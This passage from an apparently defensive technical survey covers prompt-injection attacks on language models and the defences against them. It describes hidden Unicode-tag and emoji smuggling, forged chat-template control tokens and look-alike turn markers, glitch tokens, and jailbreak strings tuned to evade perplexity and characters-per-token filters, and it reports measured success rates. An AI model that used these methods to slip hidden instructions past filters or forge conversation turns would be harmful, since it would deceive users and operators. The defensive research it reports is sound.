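Some providers already filter invisible characters, but their protection varies by product and changes over time. Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* reports that Microsoft had fixed a flaw involving Tags in its Copilot assistant by August 2024. In September 2025 the security company FireTail tested several assistants with Tags. Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek were vulnerable, while ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted, according to BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*. Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025) reports that Google classed the problem as social engineering, leaving users to protect themselves, and planned no fix.

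Variation selectors can hide text in the same way. FireTail's *Peek a boo 🫣 emoji smuggling and modern LLMs* (January 2026) describes hiding a message behind an ordinary moon or smiley face emoji. The company tested the method on Gemini, which it already knew was vulnerable to Tags.

Claude resisted Tags in FireTail's September test, but not every Anthropic product did. Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills*, a security researcher's blog post from February 2026, describes hiding Tags in a "skill", a file of instructions that gives an agent a new ability. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, followed the hidden instructions and ran a command. When the researcher tried again on February 10, Claude Code consistently detected the characters and refused, although the researcher couldn't tell whether Anthropic had intended the change. Anthropic's chat site, claude.ai, still had no such protection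 for skills.

An application that depends on a provider's filtering could therefore lose protection when it switches models or products, or when the provider updates one. Running its own filter avoids this. trackr.live's *Invisible Unicode Tags Smuggle Instructions Past Your LLM Filter* adds that cleaning a message before logging it destroys the evidence of an attack, so the application should also keep the original bytes where the model cannot read them.

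### Keeping the invisible characters that people need

The simplest filter removes all invisible characters, but some languages need them. In Persian, the same six letters mean "names of" without a zero-width non-joiner and "a letter" with one, according to the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026). The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" is misspelled without its non-joiner, and removing the zero-width joiner from the Sinhala name of Sri Lanka makes the first word look wrong. Many emoji also break. A family emoji splits into separate people, and the flags of England, Scotland and Wales turn into plain black flags.

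Most invisible characters in ordinary files seem harmless. Embrace The Red scanned two public collections of skills for them and found mostly emoji, plus a few test cases for security scanners. Rejecting every file with an invisible character would have blocked legitimate files without stopping any attack.

The Unicode Consortium's solution is to allow each joiner only where it has a job to do. Its rules are for identifiers, but a filter for prose can adapt them:

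- A non-joiner may stand between two letters that would otherwise connect, as in Persian.
- A non-joiner may also follow a virama, a sign that removes a consonant's built-in vowel, if another letter comes next.
- A joiner may follow a letter and its virama, unless a vowel sign comes next.

The standard writes these rules as regular expressions, so a program can check them exactly and quickly.

Emoji can have their own allow list, because Unicode publishes lists of the recommended sequences. Only three flags in general use contain Tags, so the filter can permit those exact sequences and reject every other Tag. It can also permit a variation selector only after a character that has a registered variant. This doesn't change how ordinary English text looks, since a variation selector after a plain letter has no visible effect.

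Graves instead suggests looking for the patterns that known encoding schemes use. That would spare Indic scripts and emoji, but it is a deny list, and an attacker who knows the patterns can invent a new one. The context rules describe what is allowed, so they also stop schemes nobody has thought of yet.

The context rules still leave a little room for hidden data, because where a joiner is optional and makes no visible difference, its presence or absence can carry one bit. The Unicode Consortium acknowledges that most of the sequences its rules allow in Tamil look the same with and without the joiner, and it lets programs set tighter limits for such scripts. A twelve-character instruction took 96 invisible characters in Graves's zero-width encoding, so hiding it with optional joiners would take 96 suitable places in the text, and the model would still have to work out how to decode it.

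Direction marks need a similar compromise. Some affect only the text next to them, while others reorder everything up to a closing mark, so a person sees the words in a different order from the one the model receives. The Unicode Consortium permits three marks of the first kind in the display names of email addresses and forbids the second kind. A filter could apply the same rule to messages, but it would reject some legitimate text that mixes Arabic or Hebrew with English.

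## Keeping control tokens out of untrusted text

Cleaning up characters does not remove control strings, because many consist of letters, vertical bars and angle brackets that anyone can type. Whether a string becomes a control token depends on the tokenizer, which runs on the operator's own server. The operator can therefore block forged control tokens without error, whatever text an attacker writes. How much this protects the model is less clear, and the results of two experiments from September 2026 seem at first to conflict.

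### One encoder for two kinds of text

A chat server usually builds the whole prompt as one string by filling a chat template with the system message, the user's question and any web pages or tool results. The tokenizer first searches this string for entries from a table of added tokens, which lists control strings with their numbers, and replaces each one it finds with its number. It then encodes the remaining text. Most current models do this with byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts from the smallest units of text and repeatedly joins neighbouring pairs, following rules learned from a large body of text.

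The template needs the tokenizer's table to turn its own markers into control tokens. But once the server has joined everything into one string, the tokenizer can't distinguish a marker from the template from the same marker in a stranger's email, so it converts both.

Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, gives an example from Microsoft's Phi-3 model. By default, the thirteen characters that mark the start of an assistant turn become a single control token, 32001. With a different setting, they become six ordinary tokens. Willison was relaying a warning from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who compared the default behaviour to SQL injection.

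A forged control token can do damage even if the model never follows an instruction. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44222* (2026) describes a flaw in vLLM, a program for running language models on servers. If a text message spelled out the placeholder that normally marks the position of an image, the server looked for image data that did not exist, and the process crashed. Rapid7 lists versions from 0.6.1 until the fix in 0.20.0 as affected.

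To rule out all such forgeries, a server has to meet the condition that Yang and colleagues state:

*E*(*t*) ∩ *C* = ∅ for every *t*

The tokens that the encoder *E* produces from an attacker's text *t* must never include any of the chat template's control tokens, *C*. A standard tokenizer fails this requirement in the simplest case, where *t* is just a control string. An operator can fix this by changing the text before encoding it or by changing the encoder.

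### Deleting, masking and escaping control strings

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) describes an early filter that changes the text. Its prompt format uses five reserved tokens to separate the application's instruction from untrusted data, and the filter deletes the five corresponding strings from the data. It repeats the deletions until the text stops changing, because deleting one string can create another, just as deleting "DROP" from "DRDROPOP" leaves "DROP".

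The filter also deletes every pair of hash marks. The reserved tokens replaced text markers that began with three hash marks, and Chen and colleagues found that a forged marker beginning with two was still somewhat effective. But the deletion also turns a Markdown document's second-level headings into plain text and its third-level headings into first-level ones.

An attacker can also write text that resembles a marker but isn't on the filter's list. Chen and colleagues tried variants with a single hash mark, different capitalization, a missing colon or a typo. These passed the filter. Similar variants succeeded 61 to 93 percent of the time against two undefended models, but at most 1 percent of the time against the StruQ versions of those models.

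Training accounts for most of that difference. At least half of the training examples were ordinary. The others had a second instruction hidden in the data, and the correct answer ignored it. Attack text generated by an optimisation program with access to the trained models' internals still succeeded 58 percent of the time on one model and 56 percent on the other.

A filter can mask or escape a control string instead of deleting it. Masking replaces the string with a neutral placeholder, and escaping swaps in characters the tokenizer does not match. Yang and colleagues tested an escaping filter that uses full-width letters and symbols. Such escaping is safe only if no later program applies NFKC normalization, which would turn the full-width characters back into the original control string.

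Escaping designed for web pages is even less suitable. Rashidi (2026), in *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, studied Handlebars, a program that fills templates with text and escapes HTML by default. It rewrites angle brackets, which breaks three of the marker styles Rashidi tested, but it leaves Markdown headings and speaker names followed by a colon unchanged. With GPT-4o mini, escaping cut the success rate of one angle-bracket style from 56 to 12 percent, but attacks using speaker names succeeded every time with or without it. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted almost every attack in both conditions, so the choice of model mattered more than the escaping.

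### Tokenizer settings that treat markers as text

Changing the encoder leaves people's text unchanged. Hugging Face tokenizers have had a `split_special_tokens` setting since August 2023. When it is on, the tokenizer encodes a control string as several ordinary tokens, as in Willison's second example. Willison also suggested that Hugging Face's function for filling in chat templates should handle the problem by itself, but he asked for confirmation.

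Yang and colleagues audited 256 of the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on a public hub, leaving out those that had no chat template or whose tokenizer needed custom code to load. They filled each template with test conversations to find which control tokens it used, then put the matching strings into a user message. All 256 tokenizers turned at least one of these strings into a control token, and 99.6 percent also did so through the template function.

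With `split_special_tokens` on, control tokens could still be forged in 56.6 percent of the tokenizers. The setting affects only tokens that the model's configuration labels "special", and many developers don't apply that label to the markers around tool calls, tool results and the model's reasoning. The problem affected 84.7 percent of Qwen tokenizers and 72.2 percent of DeepSeek's, but none of the sixteen from Meta, Google and OpenAI.

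Zhan and colleagues found the same gap in a separate survey of 400 popular chat models, which they grouped into 67 distinct configurations because many models share a tokenizer. In 33 configurations, covering 255 models, the setting left between 1 and 19 tool or reasoning markers open to forgery. Agents read web pages and email as tool results, so the tool markers surround the text most likely to come from a stranger.

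Yang and colleagues also generated 16,415 altered control strings by changing capital letters, inserting spaces or invisible characters, and applying full-width or normalised forms. Without a defence, 27.3 percent of them produced a control token. The rate is probably this high because some of the changes have no effect on certain strings, such as normalisation applied to plain English letters. The setting reduced the rate to 5.1 percent overall, but only to 18.3 percent on Qwen3.8-27B.

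OpenAI's tokenizer library, tiktoken, is stricter by default. It stops with an error when a text contains a control string, according to notes in a copy of its source code hosted by GeneNetwork. An operator can set `disallowed_special` to an empty list to encode such strings as ordinary text instead. The default prevents forged control tokens, but it also lets a single control string block an entire shared document.

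Calling the BPE stage directly bypasses the table of added tokens, but Zhan and colleagues warn that it also skips the steps that prepare text for BPE. The output loses leading spaces and some accents, and an emoji produces no tokens. A programmer who tests only the control strings will not notice, because those contain plain characters and come out correctly.

### An encoder with no path to a control token

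A more thorough remedy is to use control tokens that no text can produce. *Control Tokens*, part of the French AI company Mistral's documentation, describes this design. In Mistral's first format, the markers around a user's instruction were ordinary text, so users could type them. Later versions insert the markers directly as numbers and encode each message separately. The documentation prints names for the markers only so that people can discuss them.

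This protects a model only when the software that runs it follows the same design. Yang and colleagues forged user turns in Mistral's Ministral-3-8B with a 100 percent success rate when they used standard tokenization.

Their own remedy, nameless tokenization, converts an existing tokenizer in a few steps:

1. Make a copy of the tokenizer, empty its table of added tokens, and remove the step that automatically adds markers at the start or end of a text. The copy is the content encoder.
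2. Fill in the chat template with placeholders where the messages belong.
3. Find the control strings in this trusted text and replace them with their numbers.
4. Put the messages in place of the placeholders, and use the content encoder for everything that is not yet a number.

The content encoder can produce only tokens that BPE can build from ordinary text, so its output never contains a control token (*E*(*t*) ∩ *C* = ∅), and it needs no list of forbidden spellings. None of the 16,415 altered strings produced a control token. A filter with a complete list of control strings also blocked all of these strings, but it had to change the messages.

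Emptying the table is enough only if BPE cannot build a control token by itself. Zhan and colleagues found an exception in the open model Kimi-K2, which keeps five of its tool markers in the ordinary vocabulary. For such tokenizers, they treat encoding as a search for a path through the text, where each step covers a piece of the text with one token. They remove every step that uses a control token and take the shortest remaining path. A path always exists because the vocabulary has a token for each of the 256 possible bytes. An operator therefore has to check where a model stores its control tokens before relying on the simpler method.

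Neither method affects ordinary messages much. Nameless tokenization produced the same tokens as standard tokenization for every harmless prompt that Yang and colleagues tested. Zhan and colleagues ran a similar encoder on 545 tool outputs from one set of agent tasks and 17 from another, and it changed no tokens.

The remedies differ in their effect on text that discusses control strings, such as a server log or a programming guide. Yang and colleagues gave five models 200 tasks about blocks of text that contained the models' own markers. A model had to copy the block, name the first marker, count the markers or replace each one with "REDACTED". The table shows the share of correct answers.

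| Defence | Copy | Name first marker | Count | Redact | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 20.0% | 6.4% | 0.8% | 8.5% |
| Deletion | 0.0% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| Masking | 0.0% | 9.2% | 32.8% | 50.0% | 23.0% |
| Escaping | 0.0% | 9.2% | 39.6% | 47.6% | 24.1% |
| Nameless tokenization | 74.0% | 81.2% | 42.8% | 41.6% | 59.9% |

The undefended models do badly because copying a marker can mean producing the token that ends their own turn. Deletion does even worse because it removes what the question is about. The test blocks are artificial, so the scores don't measure how often such text appears in practice. An assistant that helps programmers work with language models could receive it every day.

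### Text that only looks like a turn boundary

Nameless tokenization keeps the attacker's characters in the prompt, and a model can react to how a marker looks even when the marker is ordinary text. To measure this, Yang and colleagues gave five models three simple tasks, such as judging whether a review was positive. They added an instruction to the untrusted text to reply with a particular code, and varied only what came before that instruction.

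A forged user turn appears to end the user's message and start a new one. The other forgeries imitate a system message or a tool result. These are the average success rates when the real system message only described the task.

| Before the injected instruction | Standard tokenization | Nameless tokenization |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 62.4% |
| Misspelt look-alike markers | 93.0% | 93.0% |
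| Forged user turn | 99.9% | 92.8% |
| Forged system turn | 46.9% | 68.0% |
| Forged tool result (two models) | 33.1% | 7.4% |

Keeping control tokens out of untrusted text did little to stop forged user turns. They succeeded 30.4 percentage points more often than a plain instruction even when their markers were ordinary text, and real control tokens added only another 7.1 points. An attacker doesn't need to spell the markers correctly, since misspelt ones worked 93.0 percent of the time.

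Forged system turns became more effective under nameless tokenization. Their success rate rose from 25.7 to 90.9 percent on Llama-3.1-8B and from 8.8 to 51.7 percent on Google's Gemma-4-31B. Without the control tokens, the forged markers and the instruction all stay inside the user's message. Yang and colleagues did not establish why some models follow the instruction more often there. Deletion and escaping also raised the average success rate, to 64.5 and 59.7 percent respectively, so the increase is not unique to nameless tokenization.

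By contrast, the figure for forged tool results fell, although nearly all of the drop came from Qwen3.8-27B. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model has no basis for treating a tool result as genuine unless the proper tokens surround it.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, suggest that imitating the appearance of a role works because models confuse a text's style with its role. They placed the same neutral web text between different role markers and trained a small classifier to identify the markers from a model's internal activity. In a conversation about gardening, the classifier rated passages in the style of the model's private reasoning as 85 percent reasoning with the correct markers, 83 percent with no markers, and 85 percent when user markers surrounded the whole conversation. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded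 2 percent of the time where this confusion was lowest and 70 percent where it was highest.

That conversation ran on gpt-oss-20b. The result agrees with Yang and colleagues' figures for the same model, which show that a forged user turn succeeded 100 percent of the time with or without control tokens.

Even ordinary punctuation can lead a model to write the wrong kind of text. In *I sent Claude Opus 5 "- – -" and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer* (July 2026), the blog Austin's Nerdy Things reports that the model often wrote an entire document when sent only a Markdown divider. In the blog's tests, a one-line system prompt describing a user and a conversation stopped this in all 24 trials.

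### What changes when the system message defends the prompt

Yang and colleagues repeated their tests with the extra sentence that tells the model to treat the user's message as data. With that sentence added, closing the channel helped much more on some models. The last two columns of the table contain the same characters and differ only in their tokens.

| Model | Plain instruction | Misspelt markers | Forged turn, control tokens | Forged turn, ordinary tokens |
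|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.0% | 2.0% | 8.1% | 2.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.1% | 54.1% | 98.3% | 50.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.0% | 23.0% | 99.0% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.2% | 36.1% | 45.9% | 41.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.0% | 100.0% | 98.3% | 100.0% |

On Llama and Ministral, the extra sentence stopped nearly every plain instruction, but forged turns with real control tokens almost always got past it. Nameless tokenization cut the success rate of those forged turns by 48 percentage points on Llama and 76 on Ministral. On Gemma, the sentence alone accounted for most of the drop in successful attacks, and on gpt-oss-20b neither measure helped. The success rate of forged tool results on Qwen fell from 53.4 to 0.7 percent.

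An attacker who can no longer use control tokens can switch to misspelt markers, which still worked in more than half of the attempts on Llama. Reducing that rate further probably requires training. Yang and colleagues tested a model with an architecture modified to represent instructions and data differently. No attack succeeded more than 0.3 percent of the time, and adding nameless tokenization did not reduce the rate further. However, the model was right on 74.7 percent of harmless tasks, compared with 86.1 percent for an otherwise similar model without the change.

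A developer who can't retrain a model can still combine nameless tokenization with a defensive system message. Both take little effort. With both in place, forged user turns succeeded at most 50 percent of the time on four of the five models. With real control tokens, they had succeeded up to 98 percent of the time on two of those models.

### The same characters with different tokens

Zhan and colleagues studied agents, which can do more harm than chatbots. Their main tests used InjecAgent, a benchmark in which an agent calls a tool and receives a result containing a hidden instruction. The attack succeeds if the agent then calls the tool the attacker named. In the "direct harm" cases, this tool does something damaging, and in the "data stealing" cases, it retrieves private data for the attacker.

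The researchers put a forged system turn into a tool result and encoded it once with control tokens and once with ordinary tokens. The characters were identical, so any difference in the agent's behaviour had to come from the tokens.

Ordinary tokens also made the prompt longer, by between 7 and 33 tokens, and the extra length might have changed the agent's behaviour. The researchers therefore added a control condition. They kept the control tokens but split ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result into unusual pieces, until the prompt had exactly as many tokens as the version without control tokens. The difference between the two is

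Δ = *S*(matched) − *S*(split)

where *S* is the attack success rate, "matched" is the control condition and "split" is the version with ordinary tokens. Splitting words this way changed the success rate by at most 1.7 points, so length was not the cause.

| Model | Plain words, direct harm | Matched, direct harm | Split, direct harm | Δ, direct harm | Δ, data stealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6% | 97.8% | 39.7% | 58.2 points | 50.2 points |
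| GLM-4.5 | 0.0% | 71.1% | 11.1% | 60.0 points | 65.5 points |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 31.1% | 84.8% | 26.2% | 58.6 points | 39.3 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.4% | 83.4% | 75.3% | 8.1 points | 0.5 points |

Removing the control tokens lowered the attack's success rate by 39 to 66 points on three of the four model families. On Llama and Seed-OSS, the forged markers then succeeded less often than an attack that wrote out the roles in plain words.

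Qwen3-8B is the exception, apparently because it infers from the text that a new turn has begun. The model normally writes out its reasoning before it acts. When the researchers switched this reasoning off, the direct-harm gap widened from 8.1 to 49.8 percentage points, mostly because the success rate with ordinary tokens fell from 75.3 to 35.8 percent. Attacks with control tokens worked slightly better.

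Zhan and colleagues trace the effect to the tokens' vectors. A model uses each token's number to look up its vector, a long list of numbers adjusted during training, in a table. During training for conversation, a control token appears only at real boundaries, so its vector may come to signal that a new turn has started. In three pairs of models, the version trained to follow instructions responded more strongly to control tokens than the version without that training.

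The gap was smaller on AgentDojo, at 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for Qwen3-32B. AgentDojo gives agents longer tasks and counts an attack only if it achieves its goal. On InjecAgent, forged tool markers of the kind that `split_special_tokens` misses produced gaps of 9.4 to 19.9 points on the four models that have such markers, so missing them has practical consequences.

### Why the two studies weigh the token differently

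Yang and colleagues concluded that, with a simple system message, appearance matters much more than the token. Zhan and colleagues found that the token accounts for most of the attack's effect on most models. Both groups kept the characters fixed and changed only the encoding, and both tested Llama-3.1-8B, so comparing their results can show why they differ.

In Yang and colleagues' first test on Llama, control tokens raised the success rate of a forged user turn by only 0.3 points, because the attack already succeeded 99.7 percent of the time with ordinary tokens. With the defensive sentence, they raised it by 48.3 points, not far from the 58.2 points Zhan and colleagues measured in direct-harm cases. All three comparisons use the same model, so the difference comes mainly from how often the attack succeeds without control tokens.

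Zhan and colleagues attempted harder attacks. The instruction came from a tool result, which models learn to trust less than a user, and it asked for a tool call unrelated to the user's task. Written in plain words, without control tokens, the instruction succeeded in between 0 and 58 percent of cases, so control tokens could still raise the success rate.

A similar ceiling hid the effect of splitting markers in earlier work by Deng and colleagues. When they split Qwen3-8B's markers into single characters, the probability of the attacker's tool call fell only from 100.00 to 99.99 percent. Zhan and colleagues reproduced that change, but found that the same split lowered the attack's success rate by 54 percentage points when the model wrote its whole response.

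So the 7.1-point figure probably understates what an operator gains by blocking control tokens for an agent that already resists plain injections. But the 39-to-66-point figures overstate the protection against an adaptive attacker, because some ordinary tokens affect a model much as control tokens do. Zhan and colleagues searched more than a hundred alternative spellings for each model, and the best one came within 1.6 to 12.2 points of the undefended direct-harm success rate. On Llama, the best spelling succeeded 92.2 percent of the time.

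All of those spellings satisfy *E*(*t*) ∩ *C* = ∅. The condition guarantees that untrusted text contains no control tokens, but a model can respond to tokens outside *C* as if they were control tokens. A filter could add the known substitutes to its list, but they are ordinary pieces of text, they differ between models, and nobody has a complete list of them.

### Glitch tokens

Some ordinary tokens cause errors even though they don't imitate control tokens. A glitch token is a vocabulary entry that a model handles incorrectly, for example by repeating a different word when asked to copy it. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) attributes glitch tokens to their appearing too rarely in the training text for the model to learn a stable vector.

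Glitch tokens remain common in current models. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked models to repeat every token in their vocabulary, spell it and count its characters. Llama-3.1-8B failed at least one of these tests on 17.17 percent of its tokens, and Qwen3.8-27B on 11.86 percent. Many of these failures are harmless, since a model can miscount the letters of a word it understands. Others make the model misunderstand a request. One model correctly described "fort awesome" as a library of icons, but described "fortawesome" as a game about building forts.

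An attacker could use a glitch token to make the model read something different from what a human reviewer sees, and the text would pass every check for control tokens. But each model has a finite number of glitch tokens, so a program can check text against a list of them. Rejecting them all would block too much ordinary text. Tang and colleagues instead replace a glitch token with other tokens that spell the same characters, after testing which combination the model handles best.

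This repaired an average of 85.10 percent of glitch tokens across ten models and did not break any normal ones. Deleting the tokenizer's rules for building glitch tokens was less successful. Qwen's tokenizer builds "Infrastructure" from the glitch token "rastructure", so the deletion stopped it from forming "Infrastructure" as a single token, and the model then failed the tests on a word it had previously handled correctly.

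## Measuring whether text reads like natural language

Attackers can use an optimisation program to find unreadable strings that contain only permitted characters and no control tokens. To stop these strings, a filter must also check that the text reads as coherent natural language. No exact check for this exists, so programmers rely on scores, each of which measures something slightly different from what they want.

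### Fluency, coherence and harm

Text is fluent if each word is a likely one to follow the words before it. It is coherent if its sentences belong together, so that a reader can follow a topic from one to the next. It is harmless if the target model can read it without doing something its operator or user would object to. A text can easily have one of these properties and lack another:

- "The council approved the budget on Monday. The penguins therefore need a new battery. She put it back in the drawer." Each sentence is fluent, but together they make no sense.
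- "mtg now thurs, bring q3 nos + laptop" makes sense to a colleague and harms nobody, but it is not fluent.
- The email that fooled ChatGPT with a story about a company restructuring is fluent and coherent, but not harmless.

The unreadable strings that optimisation programs produce are neither fluent nor coherent, so a fluency score alone can catch them. It is much less clear what a good fluency score indicates about other text.

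### Perplexity and the ten-token window

The usual score is perplexity. A language model reads the text from left to right and gives each token a probability based on everything before it. For a text *x* of *n* tokens,

PPL(*x*) = exp(−(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁))

where the sum runs over all the tokens. This is the geometric mean of 1/*p*. If every token has probability 1/20, the perplexity is 20, as if the model had to pick from 20 equally likely tokens each time.

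Suppose that in a text of 100 tokens, 95 have probability 1/20 and five have probability 1/50,000. Then

log PPL = (95 × ln 20 + 5 × ln 50,000) / 100 = (284.6 + 54.1) / 100 ≈ 3.39

and the perplexity is about 30. Five wildly improbable tokens have raised the score only from 20 to 30, a difference far too small to act on, because ordinary messages vary by much more. An attacker can therefore hide a short string of gibberish in a long, normal message.

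A windowed filter computes the perplexity of short stretches of text and rejects the whole text if any stretch scores too high. If a ten-token window contains all five rare tokens and five ordinary ones, its perplexity is √(20 × 50,000) = 1,000.

The placement of the filter's windows affects the scores. If the filter cuts the text into fixed blocks of ten tokens, a boundary might leave three rare tokens in one block and two in the next, so the blocks score about 209 and 96. A window that moves along one token at a time always finds the worst ten-token stretch. This takes some extra arithmetic but no extra runs of the model, which has already given every token its probability.

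Perplexity also measures coherence, but only weakly. When a report on a budget suddenly turns to penguins, the word "penguins" has a low probability. The effect soon fades, because once the word is in the model's context, the rest of the sentence is easy to predict. If the change of subject lowers the probability of three tokens from 1/20 to 1/2,000, the perplexity of a 100-token text rises from 20 to 23. Measuring perplexity over a shorter window would show the jump more clearly, but a surname or a product code would cause a similar jump.

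### The first tests, in 2023

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested both kinds of filter on five open models. The attack added an unreadable 20-token string to a harmful request. They set the whole-text threshold at the highest perplexity of any test request without an added string, and the windowed threshold at the highest perplexity of any ten-token window in those requests. On each model, the whole-text filter passed at most 1 percent of the attacks, and the windowed filter passed none.

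They then tried an attacker who knew about the filter. They gave the optimisation program low perplexity as a second goal and varied its weight. With a weight of 0.1, nearly all the attacks passed the whole-text filter, but only 20 percent passed the windowed one. With larger weights, the added string no longer helped the attacker. The program could rarely find a string that both worked and read well.

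Strings shorter than 20 tokens worked better for the attacker. With the same weight, ten-token strings succeeded 52 percent of the time on average without a filter, and 32 percent of them passed the ten-token windowed filter. The corresponding figures were 34 and 27 percent for five-token strings, and 32 and 17 percent for 20-token strings.

Jain and colleagues thought perplexity filters were promising, but found that the filters flagged about one in ten ordinary instructions. They considered this too many to reject outright, so they suggested sending flagged messages to other defences. They also attributed the attacker's difficulties to the weak search programs of the time, and left open whether stronger ones would appear.

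### Counting pairs of tokens

Measuring perplexity normally requires a neural network, which takes computing power and which an attacker may be able to fool. Perplexity scores from different models also can't be compared. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) describes a much simpler filter that needs only a table of how often each pair of neighbouring tokens, called a bigram, occurs in a large body of text.

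They counted bigrams in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, scientific papers, Reddit posts, computer code and other text. The probability that token *b* follows token *a* is

*P*(*b* | *a*) = *C*(*a*, *b*) / *C*(*a*)

where *C* is the number of occurrences. They add one to the count of every pair, because otherwise a single unseen pair would have probability zero and make the perplexity infinite. The filter moves a window of eight tokens along the text. Eight tokens contain seven pairs, so the score of a window is

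PPL₂ = (1/*P*(*w*₂ | *w*₁) × 1/*P*(*w*₃ | *w*₂) × … × 1/*P*(*w*₈ | *w*₇))^(1/7)

The filter rejects a text if any window scores 38,276 or more. Boreiko and colleagues chose this threshold so that 99.9 percent of ordinary text would pass, and the filter also passed 99.9 percent of a separate collection of English instructions. But it rejected more than half of a set of test questions translated into Finnish, Hungarian, Czech or Polish.

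A window can contain some unseen pairs and still pass the filter. Suppose an ordinary pair has probability 1/100 and an unseen pair has probability one in a billion. A window with five ordinary pairs and two unseen ones scores (100⁵ × 10¹⁸)^(1/7) = 10,000 and passes. If a third unseen pair replaces an ordinary one, the score rises to (100⁴ × 10²⁷)^(1/7) = 100,000, and the filter rejects the text.

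The filter reduced the success of the two strongest attacks, both of which produce unreadable strings, to practically zero when attackers did not account for it. Boreiko and colleagues then adapted five attacks to the filter and tested them on ten models with 300 harmful requests. The average success rate of the strongest attack fell only from 0.89 without the filter to 0.82 with it. The largest drop was on Llama 2 7B, from 0.82 to 0.63. On the newer Llama 3.1 8B, the rate fell from 0.97 to 0.96.

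The adapted version of the strongest attack used strings of common pairs, without having to produce good prose. It did better against the filter than three other attacks in the study that were designed to produce fluent text, which averaged between 0.10 and 0.19. On Llama 2 7B, the original version relied heavily on pairs that never occurred in the trillion tokens, while the adapted version rarely used such pairs.

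A stricter threshold protects more but also rejects more ordinary text. When Boreiko and colleagues set the filter to pass only 95 percent of ordinary text, the strongest attack had a success rate of at most about 25 percent on Llama 2 7B.

They also compared the bigram filter with neural perplexity, using the first 50 requests and Llama 2 7B. The last column shows the median computation the attacker needed, relative to an attack with no filter.

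| Filter | Attack success | Attacker's computation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 1 |
| Bigram, eight-token window | 0.62 | 1.5 |
| Neural perplexity, windowed | 0.62 | 6.8 |

The texts that beat the windowed neural filter also passed one that scored the whole text. Neural perplexity filtering thus increased the computation the attack needed sevenfold but did not make it less successful. Boreiko and colleagues conclude that Jain and colleagues' results gave a false sense of security because the search program behind those results had stalled. The added computation is little protection for a defender who assumes that attackers have plenty of computing power.

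### Counting characters per token

An even simpler score requires only the tokenizer. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, wanted to catch harmful requests in a cipher or another encoding, which a capable model may be able to decode even if its safety checks can't. A tokenizer that uses byte-pair encoding has long tokens for strings that were common in its training text. Enciphered words were not common there, so the tokenizer has to build them from short pieces. The score is

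CPT = number of characters / number of tokens

where CPT stands for characters per token. Their example is a passage of 613 characters from Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits the original into 128 tokens, for a score of 613/128 ≈ 4.8. After a cipher has moved each letter three places along the alphabet, the passage has the same number of characters but takes 294 tokens, and the score falls to 613/294 ≈ 2.1.

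Zychlinski and Kainan encoded each of about 20,000 English prompts in five ways: the same cipher, reversed text, binary digits, Base64 (a standard way of writing data as letters and digits), and leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking numbers. They looked for the threshold that best separated the original prompts from the encoded ones.

| Tokenizer | Threshold | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
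| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.9% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.7% |

The overall error rate could understate how often the filter rejects legitimate messages, because five of every six texts in the collection were encoded, while hardly any are in normal use. An error rate of 0.2 percent on roughly 120,000 texts means about 240 mistakes. If all of them were on original prompts, the filter would have rejected 1.2 percent of the legitimate messages. Zychlinski and Kainan also seem to have chosen the thresholds and measured the accuracy on the same texts, so the results on new ones could be worse.

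The method works on passages as short as about three tokens, so a filter can apply it to a sliding window of, for example, five tokens and find an encoded phrase in the middle of an ordinary message. It also distinguished encoded prompts from the originals, which perplexity alone failed to do clearly with three small language models. One likely reason is that some encodings are so regular that, after a few zeros and ones, a model can easily predict more of them.

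Chinese and Arabic cause a problem, since ordinary text in these languages also has few characters per token. Zychlinski and Kainan solve it with a second tokenizer, from the older model GPT-2, which saw little besides the Latin alphabet in training. It often breaks a single Chinese character into several tokens, and each of these, when decoded separately, produces at least one character of its own. The filter adds up the lengths of the decoded tokens and divides by the length of the text:

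*R* = Σ length(decode(*t*)) / length(text)

For English, *R* is exactly 1. The Chinese greeting 你好吗 has three characters and takes six GPT-2 tokens, so *R* is at least 2. The filter can use the higher *R* to recognise that the text is in another script and avoid mistaking it for a cipher. But it still needs a way to recognise enciphered Chinese or Arabic. Zychlinski and Kainan did not study this because they saw little concrete evidence that such attacks work.

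They report no tests against an attacker who knows the threshold. Such an attacker could easily check a text, since the tokenizer is public and the calculation takes a fraction of a second. Ordinary English scores well above the threshold whatever request it contains, and so does a random list of common English words.

Shuffling a text is a simple way to see what a score measures. Shuffling the words destroys both fluency and coherence, while shuffling whole sentences mainly destroys coherence.

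| Score | What it uses | Effect of shuffled words | Effect of shuffled sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural perplexity | Each token, given everything before it | Large | Small |
| Bigram perplexity | Each token, given the one before it | Large | Only where sentences meet |
| Characters per token | The length of the tokens | Almost none | Almost none |

Neural perplexity measures fluency and a little coherence, bigram perplexity measures fluency over very short distances, and characters per token measures only whether the text uses familiar strings. None of them measures whether the text is harmless, so "Please send the report to Anna" and "Please send the passwords to Anna" would get similar scores.

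### Attacks that read well

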